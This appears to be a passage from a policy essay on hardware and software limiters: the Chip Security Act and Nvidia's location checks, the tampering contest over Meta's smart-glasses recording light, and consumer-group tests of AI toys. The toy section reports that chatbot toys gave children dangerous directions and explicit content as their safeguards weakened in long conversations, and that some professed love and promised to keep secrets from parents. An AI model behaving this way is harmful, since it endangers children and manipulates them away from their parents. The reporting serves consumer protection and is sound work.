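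Some of the bill's demands have softened too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original bill with the committee's March 2026 version and finds that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the dates are easy to check. The March version also required a rule mandating reports of any chip whose location can't be confirmed, including when there are signs of tampering. By June, the rule only "may include" this requirement. Without it, the government might never learn of a missing chip or a disabled mechanism.

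Rehman also complains, with good reason, that the inspections are "periodic" when they should be random, since a customer who knows the date can move the evidence.

### The supporters' case

Supporters of the Chip Security Act first point to smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and a House committee had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. His claim has become very hard to defend, although charges aren't convictions.

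The second argument is that the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund replies that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that these chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. It adds that trade groups want the technology proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it, and that this is impossible.

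Foster says that when he discussed the measures with Nvidia staff in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. This account of the conversation therefore comes from one side only, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill.

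Nvidia's conduct since then is better evidence. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to testify to Congress, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that location checks are infeasible.

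The checks may still fail to catch smugglers. Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that customers install on their servers, which sends data from the chips to Nvidia's cloud. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained exactly how it will check location, and that the number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the system prevents diversion. A smuggler has far more to gain than a miner did and would have every reason to leave the program off. But a missing report would itself be useful, because an inspector can go and look for a chip that should be reporting and has stopped. Nvidia had no comparable way of finding each gaming card that had escaped the mining limiter.

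Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company that rents chips in another country over the internet. The Commerce Department has begun to restrict such rentals separately.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia made its main objection in August 2025, in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they should never have them. He reasoned that a hidden control that can disable a chip is a deliberate weakness, which hackers or hostile governments may find. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. Reber did not object to optional software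 that lets owners monitor or locate their own machines.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly warned that the 2025 bill could create new vulnerabilities in American chips. A foreign hospital or bank may also hesitate to buy a chip that Washington could switch off, and may buy a Chinese one instead if it can.

The argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against the current Act, which doesn't require them. The department could satisfy the Act with inspections or with software like Nvidia's own. Reber's distinction between optional software and imposed controls is also less clear now that Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

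When it suited its business, Nvidia was willing to sell hardware that restricted what owners could do with it, so the company can't object to built-in limits on principle. But it also accidentally disabled its own mining limiter within three weeks of launch. Reber is right to worry that a similar mistake with a remote kill switch could shut down working data centres.

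## The recording light on Meta's smart glasses

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells glasses with a camera, microphones and an AI assistant in the frame. Many look like ordinary Ray-Bans. A white light on the front blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video, so people nearby can tell. People bought more than 7 million pairs in 2025, according to AP's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*.

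Meta's smart glasses won't record if something blocks the recording light. That rule is the limiter, since the light by itself only informs people. It is a hard limiter because Meta gives the wearer no setting to override it. The rule protects bystanders and does almost nothing for the owner, who is also the person best placed to break it.

### How the camera depends on the light

Meta's first camera glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021 with a 0.9 mm light. According to Meta's short white paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the light on their successor, Ray-Ban Meta, is 2 mm and blinks in a pattern. If those figures are diameters, the newer light has nearly five times the area.

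According to Meta's FAQ (2026), the light blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video, and it has no off switch. Meta says it tested different brightness levels so that people could see the light in daytime. The glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer hears it, and Meta considers a sound bystanders could hear impractical.

Ray-Ban Meta glasses also have a sensor, which Ray-Ban Stories never had, that detects when something covers the light. The camera then takes no photos or videos until the light is uncovered.

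Meta sometimes calls Ray-Ban Meta its "second generation" of glasses, counting Ray-Ban Stories as the first. But Ray-Ban Meta has also had two versions, Gen 1 from 2023 and the later Gen 2. Below, "Gen 1" and "Gen 2" refer to these two versions.

### A year of workarounds and fixes

In October 2025 journalists reported that people were charging money to disable the recording light, which meant owners no longer needed any skill to tamper with their glasses. By July 2026, sellers were offering this service in 30 American states, and one man charged $100, according to TechSpot's *Meta will disable your smart glasses' camera*. OKDiario's *Es oficial* (2026) mentions a $30 device for defeating the light, sold on TikTok Shop.

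Meanwhile, the glasses were gaining a bad reputation. Fortune (2026) cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about aspiring influencers and pickup artists who used them. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims to Have Bricked Thousands of Smart Glasses* (2026) describes how some men filmed young women without their consent and posted the footage, and how strangers then abused the women online.

On 7 July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has gone beyond covering the light and has physically tampered with it or destroyed it. Meta also promised to remove advertisements for tampering services from its platforms, ban accounts that posted them, and take legal action against the sellers.

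TechSpot calls the July update mandatory, but it isn't clear how Meta enforces that. Meta's *How to update AI glasses* explains how to turn off automatic updates, and owners of altered glasses have an obvious reason to do so.

The update also left a much simpler gap. In August, Anna Schecter, a CBS News producer, found that the glasses kept recording if she covered the light after a video had started, because they checked the light only when recording began. Meta told CBS that it had designed the check to stop people from recording with the light already covered, OKDiario reports.

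That reply doesn't fit well with what Meta had told the public. In its 2025 paper, the company wrote that the glasses disable capture if the wearer covers the light while "actively capturing photos or videos". In July 2026, it wrote that covering the light "automatically disables the camera". Most readers would have taken either sentence to apply to a video already being recorded.

Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, announced a fix in late August, and the camera now stops if someone covers the light during a recording. In *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, Schenck (2026) compares the flaw to a trick with the first PlayStation, which checked whether a disc was genuine only at startup. Meta had dealt with tampering that people paid specialists to do before it fixed this flaw, which any owner could have found by accident.

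In September, TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reported that the fix worked in an independent check.

The same month, the Dutch consumer group Consumentenbond said it had found another way to hide the light while the glasses kept recording, according to Outlook Business' *Meta's Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Under Fire*. The data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, also reported that some ways of hiding the light did not trigger the sensor. Himel called the contest over the light "a cat-and-mouse game" and told reporters he didn't think Meta would ever be done.

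### What Meta's tamper rate measures

Meta estimates that owners have tampered with less than 0.1% of all the glasses it has sold. Himel gave Semafor this figure for *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (1 September 2026), but the company did not say how many pairs that is.

Meta's rate gives fewer than 7,000 pairs when applied to the 7 million sold in 2025. The number among all pairs in use could be higher, because the rate also covers glasses sold before and after 2025, and Meta hasn't published the total. If the total were 12 million, for example, the upper limit would be 12,000.

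The figure has no lower limit either, since "less than 0.1%" is also true of 0.01%, which would be 700 of the pairs sold in 2025. Semafor inferred the "thousands" in the headlines from the percentage and the sales figures. That was reasonable, but many later news reports repeated it as if Meta had counted the glasses.

Meta can easily count only the tampering that its glasses detect. An alteration that the sensor doesn't detect leaves the camera working and may never appear in the figures. The same is true of tampering with glasses that haven't installed the July update. Nobody outside Meta can check how much tampering the company misses.

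Even if the glasses detect only one altered pair in ten, the true rate implied by Meta's figure would be below 1%, far less than the roughly 15% of large diesel pickups that American officials estimated had lost their emission controls. The officials based their estimate on sellers' records. A similar count of customers at the services that disable the light would be a useful check on Meta's figure.

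The difference between trucks and glasses also makes sense, because most people who buy camera glasses have no wish to film anyone secretly.

But even a low rate of tampering can cause a lot of harm. If 5,000 people with altered glasses each secretly filmed one stranger a week, they would film 260,000 people a year. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often they film. People who leave the light alone can also film strangers who don't notice it. Realtid's *Meta släcker kameran på tusentals "pervo-glasögon"*, a Swedish news report, points out that Meta's disabling of cameras does nothing to stop them.

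### Why people miss a light that works

The light protects a bystander only if they are facing the wearer, see the light, know what it means, and can do something about it. Meta's tamper detection ensures only that the light can be seen.

The most detailed examination of the light comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, which published a 53-page report on 10 September 2026. PPC Land (2026) describes it at length. The investigators mainly studied the Gen 1 glasses, testing them in a laboratory, taking apart the frame, and monitoring the traffic between Meta's phone app and its servers. They couldn't read the memory chip, and encryption hid most of the traffic, so the report has stronger evidence about what the light does than about what happens to the images.

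The investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Elsewhere, only people standing close to the wearer and looking straight at the frame could notice it. During video recording, the Gen 1 light alternates between dim and bright, and the Gen 2 light between off and bright. According to the report, this greater contrast makes the Gen 2 light somewhat easier to see.

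Consumentenbond also found the light hard to see outdoors, particularly from a distance. Meta says it tested the brightness for daytime use but didn't publish the results with that claim, so outsiders can't compare them with Hamburg's. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the distance at which, say, nine in ten people notice the light on a sunny street.

A bystander who does see the light may not understand it, because small white lights on gadgets usually mean that something is charging or switched on. Meta seems to accept that this is a problem, since it has begun advertising on social media and billboards to explain the light. This places an unusual burden on the public, because people who have never wanted smart glasses now have to learn how they work to know when a stranger is filming.

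Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Fortune that what people expect in public doesn't match their privacy concerns. People used to notice a photographer by the raised camera or phone. Raising a device was a far better signal than a 2 mm light, and the main attraction of camera glasses is that the wearer doesn't have to raise anything.

### When the camera works without the light

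On newer models, the wearer can also use the camera without the light coming on. The AI assistant needs an image from the camera to translate a menu or identify a building. Meta calls these uses "AI features" and distinguishes them from "active capture", in which the wearer saves or streams a photo or video. Meta announced in its 2025 paper that only active capture would switch on the light.

The Gen 1 glasses are an exception. Meta says their design requires the light to signal every use of the camera, and Hamburg's tests are consistent with this. When the wearer asked the AI about their surroundings, the Gen 1 light glowed dimly and the Gen 2 light stayed off, so only the older glasses gave bystanders a signal.

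Meta's reason is that if the light blinked throughout every conversation with the assistant, bystanders might learn to ignore it and miss the occasions when someone was saving a video of them. Meta also argues that bystanders care most about images the wearer may share, and it promises to protect bystanders in other ways when the light is off, such as by removing identifying information.

The concern that people will ignore an overused signal is serious. Drivers switch off lane-keeping systems that warn them too often, and bystanders would learn little about what the wearer is doing from a light that blinks almost constantly. But this concern supports having two distinguishable signals, such as a blinking light for recordings and a steady one for the AI, at least as well as it supports leaving the light off for the AI. Meta's paper doesn't discuss using two signals.

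The distinction also depends on what the wearer intends to do with the image. A bystander may care just as much about what Meta does with it. According to PPC Land, Meta has used European users' interactions with its AI for training since May 2025 unless they object, and the Hamburg report covers conversations through the glasses. A person in the background of an image has no say in that choice, and if the image came from Gen 2 glasses, no light alerted them.

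Bystanders' privacy then depends on Meta's promise to remove identifying information. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*, a Dutch consumer organisation published tests on 1 December 2026 that challenge Meta's assurance that the glasses obscure bystanders' faces before sending images to its servers. If the tests are right, Meta's substitute for the light doesn't work as described.

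Meta has worded its public promises carefully. Biometric Update noticed in July that the company repeatedly describes the light as signalling capture "for your gallery", which leaves out images that go only to the AI. A casual reader who sees that the light "has no off switch" could easily conclude that the camera is never on when the light is off.

Face recognition would make the gap more serious. In June 2026 *Wired* found parts of an unreleased feature, known inside Meta as NameTag, in the company's phone app. It would compare faces captured by the glasses with faces stored on the wearer's phone and notify the wearer of a match. Hamburg's investigators found database tables for grouping faces, but the tables were empty, and the investigators couldn't confirm that any recognition was active. Meta changed the software in late June, and Himel says the company is refraining from face recognition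 for now.

### The wearer's duty under European law

Hamburg's data protection authority concludes that much of the legal responsibility falls on the wearer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activity, such as a grandparent filming a birthday party, but the authority doesn't think the exemption reliably covers someone who wears the glasses among strangers. That person needs a legal ground for recording strangers, just as a company would.

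One possible ground is consent. In a 2025 case about body cameras at a Swedish transport company, the EU's top court ruled that people must receive the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, when the filming happens. The authority concluded that a dim light doesn't meet this requirement. Even a very bright light wouldn't meet it, since it doesn't show who the wearer is or what the video is for. The wearer would have to announce the recording or wear a sign.

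The other ground is a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the bystander's rights. The authority expects the bystander's rights to prevail in most everyday situations, because the glasses can record covertly. Blind and partially sighted wearers have a stronger case, since they may need the camera to find their way, and a cane or guide dog often makes them recognisable. The authority still wants each case judged on its facts.

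MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the result as a general rule against recording people outside the wearer's close family and friends. On this reading, many ordinary holiday videos are unlawful. Regulators are unlikely to pursue individual tourists, and a rule that most wearers break unknowingly will do little to protect bystanders. Demanding a better recording signal from the company that designs the glasses would be more practical.

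However, where a wearer hasn't opted out of AI training, the authority considers the wearer and Meta jointly responsible for the bystander's data, and it found that neither would usually have a legal ground for using it. That conclusion may not last, because EU governments support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI and remove people's unconditional right to object, as Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*. Although the changes wouldn't make the recording light more visible, they would make Meta's position on training easier to defend.

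### California's bill and the veto

In the United States, Meta provides the light voluntarily, much as DJI provided its no-fly zones. A California bill, SB 1130, would have changed that. AP described the bill as the first of its kind in the country.

From 2028, the bill would have required every wearable recording device to have a light or other indicator that it was recording, with fines of up to $2,500 for companies that didn't comply. It would also have banned the sale of technology designed to conceal the indicator. Anyone who secretly recorded another person in a part of a business where people expect privacy, such as a changing room, would have risked a year in jail and a $1,500 fine.

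The version that Workplace Privacy Report analysed also put a duty on owners by making it a misdemeanour to disable the indicator. PPC Land points out that this applied even if the owner never recorded anyone. Prosecutors would not have needed to find a victim, just as they don't under the federal ban on removing a truck's emission controls.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Holt (2026), in *Newsom vetoes smart glasses privacy bill*, quotes his letter, in which he objected that the definition of a wearable recording device was too broad. Newsom also noted that California already bars people from recording others without consent in private spaces. But he acknowledged the privacy risks of wearable cameras, according to Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, so a narrower bill might do better.

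The technology industry had opposed the bill on similar grounds. TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Meta, said California already had extensive laws on unlawful recording. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* adds that doing the same thing with a smartphone would not have violated the bill. The institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that the bill regulated a technology instead of the harm.

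This is a good argument against a new recording offence just for glasses, because secret filming in a changing room is wrong with any camera, and Newsom is right that California already forbids it. But it doesn't address the bill's provisions on the indicator. A recording law punishes people after someone has found out what they did, and a person who never noticed the camera has nothing to report. Victims sometimes discover only years later that footage of them is circulating online, according to *Big Brother is watching* (2026), a press release from HateAid, a German non-profit that supports victims of online abuse. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, which supported stronger rules, told AP that filming is less obvious with glasses than with a phone, which is a reason to treat the two devices differently.

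Existing recording law is also no substitute for the proposed ban on concealment products, which would have covered every brand of camera glasses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis written for a July hearing, found "significant gaps" in existing protections. Meta says it will sue people who sell tampering services, but it can choose which ones to pursue, and other makers may not sue at all.

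Pennsylvania has its own smart glasses proposal, HB 2603. Like California, the state already requires everyone's permission to record a conversation, so its legislators face the same question of what a rule about the device would add.

### The criminal complaint in Germany

Section 8 of Germany's telecommunications and digital-services privacy act bans the sale of recording equipment that is disguised as an everyday object and intended for filming or listening to people unnoticed. Notebookcheck reports that breaking this rule is a crime punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison, and that the seller can also lose its profits.

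In August 2026 HateAid filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Frankfurt. HateAid says the complaint names the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains that sell the glasses. HateAid argues that the Gen 2 Wayfarer is practically indistinguishable from the ordinary sunglasses of the same name.

Such a case could depend on the light. Meta can argue that nobody who intended to sell a spy camera would fit it with a light and make it refuse to record when the light is blocked. HateAid can reply that bystanders often can't see the light, so the filming can still go unnoticed. Hamburg's findings support HateAid's reply, but the word "intended" helps Meta, because a poor warning light doesn't prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone. A complaint is only an accusation, and HateAid itself notes that the presumption of innocence applies.

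HateAid wants a ban on selling the current glasses. It would accept glasses that people can clearly identify, for instance by a coloured marking around the camera, with protections against tampering. Unlike the light, a permanent marking shows that a camera is present even when the AI is using it silently. But it can't show whether the camera is on, and owners could try to hide the marking too.

### Restrictions since October

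Governments and businesses are increasingly restricting the glasses instead of relying on the light. On 27 November 2026 Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain called for a common European approach. They noted that the people the glasses record often haven't chosen to use them and can do little to object. At a meeting of ministers on 1 December, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, warned that some biometric features could break the EU's AI Act, but said she was confident in the existing rules.

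Two Dutch retailers, Hans Anders and Wehkamp, have paused sales, Outlook Business reports. The British Parliament decided to ban smart glasses and other wearable cameras in its buildings from 7 December, except for medical needs and disability, according to JawaPos' *Inggris Larang Kacamata Pintar di Parlemen, Produk Meta Milik Mark Zuckerberg Disorot* (2026). A British minister had said in November that the government was considering limiting where people may use the glasses and who may buy them.

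Banning the glasses at the door is crude, since it also keeps out wearers who only want to listen to music. But a doorman can enforce the ban without knowing whether the light works, and nobody inside has to watch for it. The ban does nothing for people on the street, where the light is hardest to see.

### Disabling a camera that somebody has bought

Realtid and others describe Meta as switching cameras off remotely, but Meta says it sends an update and the glasses then do the checking. Glasses with the new software can therefore enforce the rule without an order from a server, while glasses that never receive the update may not enforce it. Even so, an owner who bought a working camera can later find that Meta has changed the conditions for using it.

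Covering the light disables the camera until the owner uncovers it, but physically removing the light disables the camera permanently, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Disables Cameras On Thousands Of AI Glasses After Privacy Light Tampering* (2026), though the glasses still play audio.

The August update deters tampering much better than a warning in the terms of use. A person who pays $100 to have the light disabled now risks being left with what Semafor calls expensive Bluetooth headphones. The update also affects people who tampered with the light long before it existed, without anyone having to identify them or take them to court. PetaPixel found a man on Reddit who said he films people without consent and was unhappy about the update, although other users suggested that workarounds still existed.

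PhoneArena accepts that the update may be needed but questions whether people really own hardware if the maker can remove a core feature after they have altered it. It compares Meta with Tesla, which has remotely disabled self-driving features in customers' cars. People who buy a camera normally expect to be able to take it apart, and supporters of a right to repair and modify would say a company shouldn't punish them for doing so.

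The objection is weak for this limiter because the light exists to protect other people. Meta's response is also proportionate, since it removes only the function that the light is supposed to signal.

The objection applies more strongly to Meta's power to disable cameras than to this use of it. Meta wrote the rule, decides what counts as tampering, and carries out the penalty. In Virginia, a driver accused of tampering with a court-ordered speed limiter gets a trial, while an owner whose glasses wrongly detect tampering has to persuade the company that disabled them. A company that can disable a camera to protect bystanders could also do it to push people towards a newer model or an official repairer, and buyers would have little way of knowing which motive it had.

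If an owner drops the glasses and the recording light breaks, it makes sense for the camera to stay off, because bystanders can't tell when it is recording any more than if the owner had destroyed the light on purpose. But there is no reason to disable the camera permanently, since Meta could replace the light, test it and restore the camera. That would protect bystanders just as well and leave the owner with the product they paid for.

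## Content filters in AI toys

An AI toy's limiter has to judge whether a sentence is suitable for a small child, which is much harder than the task for smart glasses, which only have to detect whether something is blocking a light. In 2025 and 2026, consumer groups found toys whose limiters failed even though nobody had tampered with them. California and New York have banned the sale of many AI toys from early 2027.

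### From the microphone to the reply

Talking toys used to be easier to check. In 2015 Mattel sold Hello Barbie, a doll that sent a child's speech to a server, which picked a reply from thousands of prewritten lines. Mattel could read every line in advance. Today's AI toys use a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, which composes a new reply each time.

Suppose a child asks her bear why the sky is blue. A microphone records the question, and the toy sends the recording over the internet to a program that turns it into text. The toymaker's software adds instructions, such as to answer for a five-year-old and avoid certain subjects. A language model, which the toymaker rents from a provider such as OpenAI, writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Filters may check the child's question before it reaches the model, and the reply before the child hears it.

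| Layer | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Microphone, and what makes it start recording | The toymaker |
| Conversion of speech to text | Often an outside speech company |
| Instructions to the model, including the child's age | The toymaker, sometimes with details from parents |
| The language model and its trained refusals | The model provider |
| Filters on what goes in and out | The toymaker, a contractor or the model provider |

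The companies involved can be hard to identify. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that the toymaker Curio listed four outside companies in its privacy policy, including OpenAI and Perplexity, but didn't say which models its toys used. FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, came with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the owner could switch to another company's model on a website. National Law Review (2026) adds that a separate hosting provider may send updates, so a toy's behaviour can change because of an update that the company named on the box didn't write.

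Model providers generally leave toymakers to make the models suitable for children. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models directly, but it lets other companies put them in toys. Its policies require those companies to "keep minors safe", and it offers tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers have to use the tools.

Developers can easily get access to AI models. In March 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group behind *Trouble in Toyland*, reported that its researchers had built chatbots for AI teddy bears in 15 minutes. Da Costa (2026) reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that the major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Google prohibits developers from using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but PIRG found them in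 toys including BubblePal and a Miko robot, according to The Defender's *‘Not for Kids’*. When providers don't check compliance at sign-up, such rules mostly restrain developers who would have behaved well anyway.

### The first tests, in 2025

For its 2025 report, PIRG bought four AI toys: Kumma, Miko 3, Grok and Robot MINI. Miko 3 is a small robot with a screen, and Grok is Curio's stuffed rocket, unrelated to the AI model of that name. Robot MINI couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about household dangers such as knives, matches and pills, and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics both early in a conversation and during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

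Early on, all three toys tended to deflect questions about mature topics, though Kumma often gave some information first. They did worse when asked where to find dangerous household items. Grok refused most of these questions but said where to look for plastic bags. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, named likely places to find bags and matches. Kumma named likely places for knives, pills, matches and bags, sometimes while also telling the child to ask an adult.

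When the researchers switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the toy gave step-by-step instructions that a child could have followed to light a match. The answer sounded like safety advice. It began by saying that matches were for grown-ups and ended with a warning not to play with them.

The toys differed more clearly in long conversations. Grok kept refusing, even when a game about Norse warriors made weapons a natural subject. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations were dull but had little chance to drift. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

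OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". One likely reason is that the model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, the instruction that the listener is five becomes a smaller share of that text, and if the conversation already contains several unsuitable answers, another becomes more likely. A filter that checks one message at a time may not help, because each message can be only slightly worse than the last.

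A mistake earlier in the chain can also mislead the model. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game.

### Failure without tampering

None of this required tampering. The researchers used the toys as intended, by talking to them, and FoloToy itself provided the option to change Kumma's model. A filter can fail in an unmodified toy, and the parents may never find out.

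The researchers, however, were adults trying to make the toys fail, and they accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. The answers about knives and matches are more worrying, since a four-year-old could easily ask where the matches are. The tests also don't measure how often children hear such answers. The toys sometimes answered the same question differently, so a tester would have to repeat each question many times to estimate how often a toy fails.

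None of the toys alerted parents when a conversation turned to a sensitive subject. Only Curio's app gave them full transcripts, which the researchers found reasonably accurate. Miko's app offered only a summary, and it reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. FoloToy gave parents no information about what the child had done with the bear.

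### The tests of November 2026

A year later PIRG tested seven toys. All seven gave some information about where to find dangerous objects, and two gave instructions for lighting a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. Two toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, also discussed sexually explicit topics, although their makers market both for children as young as three.

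Both toys treated the user as a child at first but later stopped. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The researchers had to question the toys at length, but the panda had a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. A younger child could therefore resume an unsuitable conversation that an adult or a teenage brother had started.

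Other toys did better. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) reports that the Ebloma ILY Yeti's safeguards against mature content generally worked. Miko 3 had also improved, and parents could now switch off its chatbot while keeping its preloaded games and stories. That switch is a more dependable limiter than any filter because it doesn't rely on correctly classifying what the child or the robot says.

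Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, published its own test later that month. Its researchers gave more than 600 prompts to five toys: Grem, Lovi, Meemo Bear, BubblePal Panda and Tavlshero's AI Puppy. Most of the toys refused direct requests for sexual or violent content, but BubblePal Panda took part in a detailed fictional mass shooting, according to Jolyen's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years Over Child Safety* (2026). UA.News' *New York bans AI toys for five years* reports that most could also explain how to find or use things like matches, knives and pills. Some toys kept no transcripts for parents, and others produced transcripts with significant errors.

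The same test also found problems that a filter for sex and violence would miss, because the words themselves seem harmless. All five toys said they loved the user. Some promised to keep secrets, helped children get round their bedtime, or claimed to be more fun than school or real friends.

A filter can also pass a reply that is wrong only for the child who hears it. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. New York Governor Kathy Hochul cited a more dangerous reply from an earlier Common Sense Media test, according to FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*. When a researcher told Miko 3 that they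 liked jumping off high things, it suggested the window or the roof.

### How Kumma came back

PIRG published its findings about Kumma on 13 November 2025. A day later, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025) told its supporters that FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, including Kumma, and carried out an internal safety audit.

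Kumma was on sale again within about a month. PIRG retested it in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. In November 2026 PIRG again reported an improvement. Kumma seems to have been one of the seven toys in that round of tests. If so, it still gave some information about where to find dangerous objects.

OpenAI could act fastest. A model provider can block a toymaker's account, which cuts off the model for every toy that depends on that account, including toys already sold. FoloToy's decision to stop selling the bear did not affect those that families already owned. A provider could not cut off a toy that ran an open-weight model on its own chip.

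Even so, OpenAI could withdraw only its own models, and Kumma had explained how to light matches while running Mistral's. Only FoloToy could change the bear's instructions regardless of which model it was running, or remove the menu that let owners choose a different one.

OpenAI was enforcing its own contract, and FoloToy was responding to very bad publicity. Neither company appears to have acted because a law required it. American toys have to pass independent tests for hazards such as lead and sharp edges, but Danny Katz of PIRG's Colorado branch told Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that there were very few rules on safety testing for AI toys. Product-liability law might have made one of the companies pay if a child had been burned, but it didn't require anyone to fix the bear beforehand. The clearest legal problem PIRG found with Kumma concerned privacy. Federal law requires a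 parent's consent before a toy starts collecting a child's speech, and FoloToy didn't ask for it.

### California and New York ban the toys

California's SB 867 prohibits making or selling "any toy that includes a companion chatbot" from 1 January 2027 until 2031. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. Under the law, a toy is a physical product that a company designs, makes or markets for children under 16 to play with. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

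In California, better filters don't make a companion chatbot toy lawful. A toy bear might never say anything unsuitable, stop after 20 minutes and send parents a perfect transcript, but it is still a companion chatbot if it remembers the child, asks about her day and behaves like a friend. National Law Review points out that toymakers can't comply with the law through testing, certification or parental controls. They have to remove the companionship itself, whereas a scooter maker can make a fast scooter legal by adding a speed cap.

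Some talking toys will remain legal. The law excludes certain video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and standalone voice assistants that don't sustain relationships. A doll with recorded phrases isn't a chatbot. Toys in between will be harder to classify, such as a robot that chats warmly but keeps no memory of the child after each answer. Miko's new off switch probably wouldn't be enough to make its robot legal, because the robot would still include the chatbot.

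New York's law, S.9408A, covers toys for children aged 12 and under, so a talking robot for 14-year-olds could be legal there but illegal in California. Hochul signed the law on 24 November 2026 and it takes effect on 22 February 2027, so shops could keep selling the toys through Christmas. It expires after five years. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the law defines an AI companion as software designed to mimic an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. This definition also depends on what the toy does, so a good filter is unlikely to exempt a toy in New York either.

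New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. That should worry large retailers, and Amazon has said it will restrict sales where the toys are illegal, including sales by third parties. The law's effect on small overseas sellers who ship toys directly to customers is less clear. When Hochul signed the bill, FOX 5 NY couldn't establish whether the state would inspect toy shops.

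### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban can point out that toy makers have already had time to make filters work. PIRG found explicit conversations two years in a row, and nobody has a reliable way to certify that a toy will respond appropriately forty minutes into a new conversation. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, says in ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing* (2026) that these toys run on chatbots meant for adults, and that companion toys for young children aren't a good use of AI.

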